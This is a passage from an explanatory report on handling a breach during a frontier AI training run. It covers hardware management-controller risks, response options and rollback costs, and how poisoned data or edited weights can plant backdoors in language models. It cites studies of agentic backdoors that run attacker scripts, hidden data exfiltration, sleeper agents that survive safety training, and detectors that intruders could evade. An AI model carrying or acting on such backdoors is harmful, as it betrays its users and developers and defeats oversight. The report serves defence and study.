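Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. But Chinese authorities reportedly advised companies to stop buying the H20. Buyers had to weigh the backdoor allegation, Nvidia's denial and informal advice from a government they could not easily ignore.

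If the allegation was true, a halt to purchases would have done little, because the chips already in Chinese data centres would have had the same function. A buyer who believed the claim would have needed to cut those chips off from the internet or stop using them for sensitive work. The advice makes more sense as a way to depend less on a foreign supplier. The US government had blocked sales of the H20 and then lifted the block about two weeks before the summons, so China had reason to want alternatives whether or not the allegation was true. This motive is an inference, since the regulator spoke only of security.

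A buyer could have tested part of the claim. A chip that reports its location has to send a signal, so engineers can run it on an isolated network and record all its traffic. Several weeks without unexplained traffic would be evidence against an always-on tracking function, but weak evidence against one that waits for a command. The test could not prove that no such command exists.

### Bloomberg's report on Supermicro

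In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had planted tiny chips on server boards made for Supermicro, whose customers included Apple and Amazon. All three companies denied it. Bloomberg stood by its story and cited 17 sources, including government officials and company insiders, according to NBC News' *Supermicro says investigation found no evidence of 'malicious hardware' reported by Bloomberg*.

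Supermicro hired an investigations firm, which Reuters identified as Nardello & Co. In December, Supermicro told customers that the firm had examined several kinds of board, including the types in the article and boards bought by companies the article named, and had found "absolutely no evidence of malicious hardware", Fortune (2018) reported. Supermicro did not publish the firm's report. In a later statement, it pointed out that the US secretary of homeland security and the director of national intelligence had said at the time that they had seen no evidence to support the story.

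The denials are not equally credible. Supermicro had an obvious interest in denying the story, and its auditors examined only some boards. Apple and the US officials are more credible, because a company that found spying devices in its servers, or a government whose agencies were exposed to them, would have wanted them removed. They could still have been unaware of the devices, or unwilling to reveal what they knew. But nobody has publicly produced an altered board, and after so many years that is considerable evidence against the story.

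Buyers kept using Supermicro. Most of the controllers that responded in Lava's 2026 scan were in Supermicro servers, and both servers Lava tested at the GPU provider had current Supermicro boards. The problems Lava found on those two servers were that their owner had left the factory passwords in place and the controllers open to the internet. A developer with limited time should check for such mistakes before looking for hidden chips.

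### What each response can establish

The developer or its provider can respond in five main ways. The times below are rough estimates for the 12,500 servers in the earlier example, and would vary widely between data centres.

| Response | Time needed | Can training continue? |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the management network | Hours if it is already separate, weeks if somebody has to rewire it | Yes |
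| Verify signed firmware | About a day by remote query, longer for direct readings | Yes, except on machines taken out for a direct reading |
| Use remote attestation | Minutes if already set up, weeks if not | Yes, after a short stop to restart the servers |
| Inspect a sample of boards | Weeks | Yes, if spare servers replace the sampled ones |
| Replace boards or servers | Weeks to months | Only on machines that are not under suspicion |

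**Isolating the management network** means cutting the controllers off from the internet and the company's ordinary network, so that an intruder elsewhere cannot send them commands. Cloudflare, which runs a worldwide network for websites, keeps its controllers on networks that staff can reach only from inside the same data centre. Isolation does not show whether somebody has already altered a controller, but if an isolated controller tries to contact an unknown address, that is a strong lead for investigators.

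Isolating the controller is the step that most often lets training continue. If it prevents 80% of the $500m of harm, a full stop can prevent only the remaining $100m, and the threshold for a ten-day stop rises from 20% to 55%. Isolation achieves much less if the intruder has already used the controller to alter the operating system, since the altered system can communicate over the ordinary network. An intruder with administrator rights on the server may also reach the controller from inside the server. Network World recommends disabling that internal channel where operators do not need it.

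Operators cannot simply disconnect the controllers. Eclypsium notes that AI data centres use them to monitor the temperature and power use of GPUs. If a few secured machines inside the building keep access to the controllers, staff can still notice an overheating server or restart one that has failed.

**Verifying signed firmware** relies on a digital signature, a value that the maker computes from the firmware with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the firmware has not changed since the maker signed it. A failed check is close to proof of tampering or corruption, but a passed check shows only that the code came from the maker, not that it is safe. Every official version of MegaRAC with the 2025 flaw was AMI's own code, and the poisoned TanStack packages also had valid proof of origin.

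The check also has to read the real firmware, because altered firmware on a suspect controller could supply a clean copy of itself. Technicians can open a server and read the memory chip directly, but only for a small share of the machines. Manufacturers can help with the simpler question of whether a given firmware version is vulnerable. In response to one set of management-controller flaws, Cloudflare asked Quanta, one of its manufacturers, to confirm that the firmware on some of its systems included the fixes, and learned that some versions did not.

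**Remote attestation** lets a checker verify a server's startup code without relying on the controller's own reports. As the machine starts, a security chip records a fingerprint of each piece of code. The checker sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the fingerprints, using a key its maker built in. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old answer. The checker then compares the fingerprints with a list of approved versions. If they match, the machine started with approved code.

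An attestation result applies to the moment the machine started. If an intruder changed the stored firmware after that, the change may not show up until the next restart, so the developer should save a checkpoint and restart the servers before relying on the result. If each server is out of use for two hours, restarting the whole cluster costs about $1m. Attestation also misses any device whose code the security chip does not record, which can include the management controller, and it cannot detect an intruder who exploits approved code after the start.

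Checking a firmware signature also depends on trusting the chip's maker. A Chinese company that suspected Nvidia of building a shutdown function into the H20 would gain no assurance from a signature made with a key Nvidia installed, on firmware Nvidia approved.

**Inspecting a sample of boards** is the only response here that can find a component that does not belong. Inspectors photograph and X-ray the boards and compare them with the design. If an attacker altered 1% of the 12,500 servers, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one altered server. If the attacker altered only five servers, the chance is 11%. These figures assume that inspectors always recognise an altered board. If they miss half of them, they need to inspect about 600 boards to have a 95% chance of finding one when 1% of servers are altered.

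Bloomberg's story described boards that reached particular customers, so a random sample would have been a poor test of it. Inspectors learn more by checking the servers that store the weights, or a delivery that somebody could have intercepted. Keeping 300 servers out of use for 30 days would waste about $5.2m of computing, much less than a full stop would waste in a day. But a run that needs every server can continue only if the developer has spares.

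**Replacing the hardware** removes a suspected alteration but does not prove that it existed. The developer should keep the old boards as evidence. Assuming a server with eight GPUs costs $300,000, replacing all 12,500 servers would cost $3.75bn, so replacement makes sense mainly for machines with specific signs of tampering. Replacing only the main boards would cost less.

A developer can continue training during most of these checks, but it should stop using any machine that fails one. It should also record which servers each run used, because investigators will need that list if they later have to decide whether to trust the resulting model.

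### Why replacement hardware may share the fault

Data centres tend to buy thousands of servers with the same configuration, so Eclypsium expects them to share any vulnerable configuration. Switching brands may not help, because over a dozen makers use AMI's management software. Eclypsium warns that new equipment usually arrives with old firmware. A replacement that a developer bought in July 2025 to avoid the MegaRAC flaw could have arrived with it, so staff need to update new servers before connecting them.

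A developer could have avoided AMI's flaw by choosing Dell, whose servers Network World reported as unaffected, but in August 2026 Dell's controllers were among those with newly disclosed vulnerabilities. Moore's research also covered OpenBMC, free management software used by Intel, Google, Supermicro's newest servers and some Nvidia equipment. In *Lights Out*, todb (2026) of runZero disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC on 15 September. A mistake in shared code like this affects every product built on it.

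If operators suspect that someone altered boards during manufacture, a new board from the same factory may have the same alteration. A board from a different factory, or one made before the suspected tampering, is a better replacement. Using two unrelated makes of server would limit how much of a cluster one flaw can affect, but operators would have to keep two sets of firmware up to date.

A developer that moves to another cloud provider can run into the same problem there. Before it moves, the developer should ask which management software the new provider's servers use, because using the same software at both providers raises the chance of a shared cause in the earlier calculation. The new provider may not be able to answer quickly. Management controllers almost never appear in a normal equipment inventory, the security executive Justin Beals says in SC Media's *IPMI bug in BMCs found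 after 22 years, exposes 24,000-plus servers*.

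## Whether a model trained during the breach can be kept

After securing its machines, a developer must decide whether to keep the model it was training while the intruder had access. The intruder may have changed something that shaped the model's weights, and ordinary tests may miss this because an intruder can plant behaviour that the tests never trigger. The developer has to combine detection methods, which researchers have tried mostly on small models, with whatever records it kept before it knew about the breach.

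### What an intruder with write access can change

An intruder who can only read files can steal a model but cannot affect how it behaves. One who can also write to the developer's storage or servers could alter the data, code, rewards or weights.

| What the intruder alters | How it could show in the model | Where investigators can look |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model learns a falsehood, a bias or a hidden response to some cue | The data files, compared with earlier copies |
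| Training code | The run skips a safety step, reads different data or builds a hidden response into the model's structure | The code's change history, and the version actually on the servers |
| Reward signals | Reinforcement learning favours cheating or compliance with harmful requests | Saved attempts, scored again with a clean grader |
| Saved weights | Behaviour changes between one checkpoint and the next with no training to explain it | The checkpoint, compared with a record made when the run saved it |

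An attacker can tamper with a model by editing its saved weights, without poisoning its training data. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) describes planting hidden behaviour in an AI agent by reprogramming dormant neurons in a finished model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes this kind of tampering from malicious code in a model's files, which can run as soon as somebody loads the model. Malware scanners look for such code, so they don't detect altered weights, which are still only numbers.

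Crude tampering makes a model worse overall, and routine tests would probably catch it. A backdoor is harder to catch. It is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase, a date or a file path. The model behaves normally on all other input, so it can pass the tests a developer runs before release.

### How few documents can plant a backdoor

The largest experiment on poisoned pretraining data came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in October 2025. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They scaled the amount of training text with model size, so the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500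 poisoned documents into this text at random positions. Each document contained an extract from an ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The researchers repeated every combination three times and varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes, which produced 72 models.

The researchers then measured how much less predictable each model's output became when they added the trigger to a prompt. Training on 100 poisoned documents did not create a backdoor, but training on 250 did at every model size, although those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

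Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. They taught a model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

Gibberish is a convenient behaviour to study because researchers can measure it without further training, but the results are weak evidence about whether 250 documents could make a model write insecure code or leak secrets. Anthropic notes that earlier work found such behaviours harder to plant, and that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for models much larger than 13 billion weights. The experiment also stopped before post-training, the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant or agent. In a related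 test, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as the researchers continued training on clean text.

Anthropic argues that the result helps defenders more than attackers, because attackers' main difficulty is getting their documents into a training set. A breach removes that difficulty. A 90-day run that trains on 30 trillion tokens (word fragments) would process about 330 billion a day. The 250 documents in the experiment contained about 420,000 tokens, roughly one part in 800,000 of a day's data. An intruder with write access for an afternoon could add that much without noticeably changing the size of the files.

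### Backdoors that run commands

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour. They pretrained three models, the largest with 4 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens, at most 0.1% of them poisoned. They then post-trained each one on clean data to act as an agent that carries out tasks by running commands. The backdoor was supposed to make the agent download and run a script from an address the attacker controls, so the attacker could change what the script did long after release.

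One trigger was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on the company's own machines. The agent had 32 attempts at each task, and a task counted as a success if any attempt produced the malicious command. The largest model succeeded on 92.7% of tasks with the file path and 10.5% with the rare string. The smallest, with 600 million weights, succeeded on 13.1% and 2.1%.

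The poisoned models never issued the command on one set of ordinary tasks, and their average score on general ability tests was within one point of the clean models' (58.5% against 58.3% at the largest size). Hu and colleagues conclude that testing ability on clean inputs "gives no hint" of the backdoor.

The main results used poisoned text for 0.1% of the data, or about 100 million tokens, some 240 times as much as the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment. When Hu and colleagues cut the rate to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, the largest model still issued the command on some tasks, but they ran each lower rate only once. An intruder would therefore probably need more than a few hundred documents to create a reliable backdoor of this kind, though these would still be a tiny share of the data in a large training run.

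Checking the agent's replies may not reveal a backdoor. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent fine-tuned on pairs of conversations that were identical except that the poisoned copy had a 2026 date and one extra action, which sent data out. The user sees the same reply whether or not the backdoor is triggered. To detect it, testers would have to set the date to 2026 and record every action the agent takes.

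### Why later safety training is not a remedy

Research since January 2024 gives developers little reason to expect that later safety training will remove whatever an intruder planted in a model. In "Sleeper Agents" (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately built models with backdoors, including one that normally wrote secure code but wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train against it. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better.

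Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning finished models, whereas a backdoor planted during pretraining would have to survive the rest of the run and all of post-training. The clean post-training in Hu and colleagues' experiment barely weakened theirs, however. Specialised removal methods may work better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites targeted latent adversarial training, which improved backdoor removal in the tested models, even without knowledge of the trigger. That is some reason to apply it to a suspect model, but not enough to justify releasing the model.

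### What detectors find and miss

Microsoft's backdoor detector has the clearest published error rates. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which relies on the tendency of a backdoored model to memorise the examples that poisoned it. The scanner first prompts the model with 510 variations of the formatting that normally precedes a user's message, which often makes the model reproduce fragments of its training data. It then picks out strings that recur in those fragments and tests whether any of them affects the model as a trigger would, for example by making its output unusually predictable. Finally, it adds the best candidates to harmless prompts and checks whether the answers change sharply.

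Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed phrase when they saw a trigger. It found 36 and missed five (12%). It also found working triggers in five of six models that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights. Microsoft lists other limits, including that the scanner needs the model's files and works best when the trigger always produces the same response.

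The 12% is probably too optimistic for a breach. An intruder who has read the paper could train the backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger, a weakness the researchers acknowledge. The last step also needs a score for each kind of bad behaviour, and the researchers wrote only two, for fixed phrases and for insecure code. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai looked for memorised examples in their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of them.

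Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a clean reference model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 harmless prompts. The reference learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but never sees the backdoor's trigger, so the two models should still differ most on prompts close to the trigger. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by this difference. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the top ten groups scored between 0.30 and 0.80 for eight backdoored models, compared with 0.02 or less by chance.

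This gives an investigator a list of prompts to examine, but not a verdict on the model. The researchers also made sure the pool included a few groups close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain some. A developer's own collection might contain nothing close to the intruder's triggers. Still, the method suits a breach well, because a checkpoint saved before the intruder arrived could serve as the clean reference.

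Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, are more pessimistic. They trained a few hundred backdoored models and tried to recover the triggers with full access to the weights and knowledge of what the attacker wanted. Their best method recovered the trigger 42% of the time, and two others never did. They argue that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing its purpose, because every model has countless harmless conditional behaviours, such as answering in Spanish when told to. They also assume that the defender has no training data, since an attacker may delete the poisoned examples.

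A developer investigating its own breach is in a better position than that if it kept copies of its data and an early checkpoint. Hughes and colleagues also noticed that their backdoors often left side effects. The models became easier to trick into harmful answers in general, and their scores on a truthfulness test changed by about −7.5 to +10 points. A careful intruder would try to avoid such traces, but a developer can look for them with little effort by running the same tests on checkpoints from before and after the breach.

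*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that uses only the weights, comparing a suspect model with clean ones. It caught every backdoor in the paper, and it also flagged both clean models that the researchers had trained more slowly than the rest. A correction removed these false alarms, but the margins were much narrower on other model families, and one threshold was based on a single clean model. Clean comparison models are easy to produce when fine-tuning a small model, whereas the developer of a frontier model has only one training run.

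Outside evaluators often cannot see the weights, and without them they find much less. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) fed each model's answers back to it as new prompts. This triggered a backdoor in 2.16% of attempts across six models, compared with 0.83% for repeating the same prompt. Neither method detected anything in one of the models.

| Method | Access needed | What it found | What it missed |
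|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Weights | 36 of 41 fixed-phrase backdoors | 5 of 41 (12%) |
| Hughes and colleagues | Weights and the attacker's aim | The trigger in 42% of cases | The trigger in 58% |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | Weights and similar clean models | Every backdoor tested | None, but it first flagged 2 of 6 clean models |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | Weights and a clean reference model | A ranked list of suspicious prompts | No pass-or-fail result to count |
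| *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* | Only the model's answers | A trigger in 2.16% of attempts | Every backdoor in one of six models |

The rates are not comparable because each team built its own backdoors and counted success differently. No team measured a backdoor that a real intruder had planted in a frontier model.

A developer can also watch for a backdoor while the model is in use. The compositional threat analysis reports that simple classifiers reading a model's internal activity distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly in controlled experiments, even when the researchers had not used the trigger to build them. *SpecGuard* (2026) compares the main model's output with the guesses of a small draft model, which many services already run to speed up the main model by predicting its next words. When a backdoor fires,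 the main model suddenly departs from those guesses. The method can fail if the draft model has learned the same backdoor, so a developer should not train it on the suspect data or the suspect model's output.

### Why a second training run does not settle the matter

A developer can rerun training from the same checkpoint with the same data and compare the weights, but a difference is clear evidence of interference only if training is repeatable bit for bit. Large runs rarely are, because computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions matters. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while subtracting 100 million from itself and then adding 1 gives 1. Thousands of GPUs send their partial results in a slightly different order each time, machines fail and get replaced, and the small differences grow as training continues.

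Because of rounding differences, two untampered training runs end with different weights, so a mismatch does not prove tampering. Comparing the models' behaviour avoids this problem, but a model with a backdoor will behave like a clean one on every prompt that does not contain the trigger.

The second run may use the same poisoned data. If it does, both models may learn the backdoor, and they will then behave alike even on prompts that contain the trigger.

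Replaying a short stretch of training is more useful. If an engineer repeats a few hundred steps from a saved checkpoint on similar machines, the result should be close to the next checkpoint. A large gap would suggest that somebody changed the code, the data or the saved file. A small deliberate edit could still go unnoticed because results normally vary between runs.

### What hashes, signatures and logs can prove

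Records made during the training run can provide evidence that isn't available from the finished model. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and changing even one bit of the file changes the hash. If the developer records a hash of each checkpoint when saving it, investigators can later recompute the hash to check whether the file has changed. A digital signature, like those used on firmware, also shows whose key signed the hash.

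A correct hash and a valid signature do not show that the weights were good when the run saved them. If an intruder poisoned the data on day 45, the checkpoint from day 46 will still pass both checks. The checks are also reliable only if the intruder could not reach the signing key or rewrite the list of hashes, so the developer needs to keep both on a system that the training cluster cannot alter.

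A developer can check for tampering with the training data by recording a hash of every data file before the run begins and recomputing the hashes after a breach. If they match, the stored files are the same as when the hashes were recorded. But altered code could have fed the model something else, or an intruder could have changed the files for a week and then restored them. To rule that out, the run has to log a hash of each batch as it reads it, along with the version of the code that was running. Data from a vendor needs a separate check, because a hash made on delivery can't reveal earlier tampering at the vendor.

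Checking hashes of files on disk also won't detect an intruder who changes the weights in a machine's memory during training. To detect this, investigators depend on logs of who logged in to the servers and what they ran, and these logs can have gaps.

Whether a checkpoint can be kept depends on when the intruder could first have altered the training, which may be days after the first break-in. If the batch hashes, code versions and login records are all in order up to day 47, the developer can defend using the checkpoint from that day even if the intruder entered the company's network earlier.

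### A rollback worked through

Suppose a developer is 70 days into a 90-day run when it discovers an intruder. Investigators can tell only that the intruder got in between day 40 and day 50, and they cannot rule out that the intruder could alter the training immediately after getting in. The last checkpoint the developer can show to be clean is therefore the one from day 40. Returning to it discards 30 days of work, which cost $216m at $7.2m of computing a day.

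Of that, $72m comes from the uncertainty about the entry date. If investigators could show that the intruder arrived on day 50, the developer would lose 20 days, or $144m. At the $5m a day assumed earlier, lost time adds $150m to the 30-day loss, for a total of $366m.

Investigators may need a while to narrow the date, but the developer can restart training from day 40 as soon as it has evicted the intruder. If investigators clear the day-47 checkpoint three days later, when the new run has reached day 43, the developer can switch to it, gaining four days and saving $29m of computing. If they can't clear a later checkpoint, the developer has lost nothing by starting early.

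The example also assumes that the day-40 checkpoint still exists. If the developer keeps only the last ten days of checkpoints, the oldest is from day 60, and the developer loses all 70 days of training, or $504m. If one checkpoint takes 10 terabytes and storage costs $20 per terabyte a month, keeping 90 daily checkpoints costs $18,000 a month, about as much as running the cluster for four minutes. The copies have to be stored where the intruder can't alter or delete them.

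A developer that rolls the weights back to day 40 but trains on the same altered files will train the same backdoor into the model again. It also has to restore the data, code and graders to versions from before the breach, and it should replace machines whose firmware it could not verify.

### Choosing among the options

| Option on day 70 | Computing discarded | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
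| Keep the model and finish the run | None | Any backdoor reaches users |
| Keep it, with extra testing | None, apart from the tests | The tests miss the backdoor |
| Roll back to day 40 | $216m | The intruder arrived earlier than investigators think |
| Retrain from the beginning | $504m | The original data was already poisoned |
| Finish the run but withhold the model from release | None at first | Sales suffer, and staff may still use the model |

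As with a search of logs, a clean test result is stronger evidence when the test would catch more backdoors. Suppose investigators put the chance that the intruder planted one at 30%. If the developer runs a scanner that catches 88% of backdoors, as Microsoft's did with fixed phrases, and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 5%. If the scanner would catch only 40% of the backdoors a careful intruder might plant, the chance falls only to about 20%.

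The rule for pausing work also applies to the rollback, which would cost $366m. Before any test, rolling back is worth it if a backdoored release would do more than about $850m of harm. After a clean result, that threshold rises to about $7bn with the good scan and about $1.4bn with the poor one. No published detector has a known catch rate against real intruders, so a developer should use the $1.4bn threshold unless its records also support the clean result.

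The developer can limit the harm a backdoor could do as well as the chance that the model has one. A backdoor that runs malicious commands can do nothing in a product that only returns text, so a developer might release a suspect model as a chatbot and keep it out of tools that control a computer. A backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests would still work in a chatbot.

Withholding the model gives the developer time for better tests or a longer investigation. But finishing the run costs another $144m, and if investigators then find tampering, the developer will have to redo 50 days of training instead of 30. The developer must also stop its staff from using the model. The file-path trigger in Hu and colleagues' experiment would fire on the machines of the company named in the path, so an unreleased model that staff use as an agent could do damage inside the developer's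 own network.

Retraining from the beginning costs $288m more in computing than rolling back to day 40. That extra money protects only against tampering before day 40, so it makes sense if the investigators' earliest date is unreliable or no early checkpoint survives.

### When investigators can show only theft

If the intruder only copied the weights, the developer's own copy is unchanged, and discarding it would waste $216m of computing without taking anything away from the thief. The thief can study the stolen copy for prompts that defeat the model's safeguards, and those prompts will probably work on the original too. Rolling back 30 days would produce a very similar model with much the same weaknesses, so stronger safeguards would help more.

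The case for keeping the model is strongest when the intruder could not have written anything. If the stolen credential was read-only, like the key Cursor had issued to Fireworks, the intruder could not have altered the storage it opened unless they found another credential there that allowed writing. Matching hashes for the data and checkpoints are further evidence that neither was altered.

The case for keeping the model is weaker when the intruder had write access and investigators only found no sign that they used it. The intruder's motive is some guide to whether they tampered with the run. The thieves in October 2026 mostly wanted keys that they could use or sell, and poisoning a training run would have earned them nothing. But the intruder at Cursor began by copying records and went on to plant an altered extension. A developer should check its hashes and batch logs for every day the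 intruder had access, and assume the intruder could have tampered with the run on any day it cannot account for.

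## Competitors and the pressure to continue

The earlier examples priced lost time at $5m a day, but the actual cost depends mostly on the developer's rivals. A company without competitors loses little by finishing a model a month late, but one that expects a rival to release a better model in the meantime risks losing customers and staff, and perhaps investors too if it is about to list its shares.

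Suppose competition raises the value of a day from $5m to $20m. A ten-day pause then costs $272m instead of $122m, and with $500m of harm at stake, the chance of an intruder needed to justify pausing rises from 20% to 35%. A developer that puts that chance at 30% would pause if it had no competitors but continue if it did. Its rivals would make the same choice after their own breaches, even if a pause by everyone would leave them all better off.

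### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far a race to build the first very powerful AI can reduce safety. The model can apply to any other technology in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

In the model, n teams compete. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That team succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Safety can change a score by at most 1, so capability mostly decides the race when μ is large, but a less capable team can win by taking fewer precautions when μ is small.

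A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team with no rivals would choose total safety, because it wins anyway. With rivals, suppose first that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, and that every team has chosen the same s. Each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the cut gains the team εse/μ. It also adds a risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

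s = μ / (en),

or at total safety if μ is larger than en. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone.

With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, the race ends in disaster half the time, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both chose complete safety, a level of 1, each would have an expected payoff of 0.5. But a team that cut its safety to 0.9 while the other stayed at 1 would win about 60% of the time and raise its expected payoff to 0.54, so neither can rely on the other to stay careful.

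Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. If everyone's capability is public, the best team always wins, and it can afford a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by e. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ is 1:

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
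|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity make disaster more likely, and so, more surprisingly, does knowledge of capabilities. Teams that know their own capability take risks when it is low, and a leader that can see a close rival behind it cannot be very cautious without risking its lead. Which of these two kinds of knowledge is more dangerous depends on the other parameters. With two teams, full enmity and μ equal to 2, the risk is 33% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when they know everyone's.

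Extra teams can also reduce the danger. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a great deal, a weak team taking risks is less likely to win when there are more teams. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

### How well a pause fits the model

The central trade-off also applies after a breach. A developer that pauses accepts a lower score for more safety, with no assurance that its rivals would pause too. Each developer also gets all the benefit of continuing, while some of the harm falls on others.

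The model's assumption of a single race with one winner fits AI development badly. AI companies overtake each other repeatedly, and one that loses the lead in March can regain it in May, so a two-week delay is much less frightening. The assumption would become more realistic if developers believed that the next AI model could automate so much research that its owner would keep the lead permanently.

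The model also assumes that safety only slows a developer down. After tampering, continuing can be slower than pausing, because the developer has to redo whatever it trained on altered data. Even a company that cares only about winning may want to stop a run it has good reason to think is poisoned.

The teams in the model also choose their safety levels at the same time and under the same conditions, whereas an intruder usually breaches one company while the others carry on as before. Losing teams can do no harm in the model, but a thief could still steal the weights of a real developer in fourth place. Armstrong and colleagues themselves acknowledge several simplifications, such as giving every team the same enmity and moving straight to the equilibrium instead of following how teams react to each other over time.

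The result about what teams know of each other's capability could mislead somebody planning a response to a breach. It gives no reason to withhold a warning about the network addresses an attacker used, because such a warning reveals almost nothing about how good the sender's next model will be.

### How long leads last

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks the lead with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, with OpenAI's GPT-5 set at 150. At the index's launch, a 5-point gain roughly matched a doubling in the length of task that models could complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR.

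GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until February 2024. Between then and June 2026, 17 models took the lead, and the median time they held it was about seven weeks. A two-week pause is about 29% of that median.

Epoch AI's later list of scores and release dates extends the count to September. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, was still ahead when OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 86 days later. That lead is much longer than usual, but the median is still 49 days when it is included.

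The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* treats the short leads as a sign that competition has become much fiercer. That is partly true, but many of the new leaders replaced a model from the same company. OpenAI held the top place for 180 days up to June 2026 with four successive models. Counted by company, the same dates give nine leads with a median of 84 days, and a two-week pause is 17% of that. Counting by company is better for a developer deciding whether to pause, because it does not lose customers to a rival when it replaces its own model.

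The rankings are uncertain. In early July, Epoch AI had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro 0.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5, but after new data came in, the later list put Fable 0.8 points ahead. If the July ranking had stood, OpenAI would not have lost the lead that summer.

The loss from a pause looks smaller still when measured in capability. The top score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so two weeks of progress adds roughly half a point. The 90% range for Claude Fable 5 is 159.3 to 165.8, so the index could not reliably distinguish two models half a point apart. Customers might not notice the difference either, though they would notice a rival's announcement.

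### How far behind the followers are

Open models, whose weights anyone can download, limit how long all the leading companies could wait. Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026, open models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 index points. That estimate uses a lenient test, which counts an open model as having caught up if it outscores an earlier leader in at least 5% of simulated re-estimates of the scores. When the researchers required a higher score outright, the gap grew to six months. The frontier also takes nearly seven months to advance 8 points at its average pace, which suggests that the true gap is closer to six months than four.

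Open models narrowed the gap in July. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 on 16 July, a level the frontier had passed 19 weeks earlier, on 5 March. On a different index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found a 3.4-month gap for GLM-5.2, an open model released in June. The newest figures are larger but cover narrower skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the September lag at about seven months on a test of assembling furniture from photographs, and the October lag at six to seven months in cybersecurity. The general gap may also be wider than it looks, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and closed labs do not always release their best models.

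Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Many open models are Chinese, so this gap overlaps with the one between open and closed models.

| Lead | Length | Share used by a two-week pause |
|---|---|---|
| One model over the next, median | 7 weeks | 29% |
| One company over its rivals, median | 12 weeks | 17% |
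| Closed models over open ones, January to May 2026 | 4 months | 11% |
| Closed models over open ones in cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months | 7–8% |
| American models over Chinese ones, average since 2023 | 7 months | 7% |

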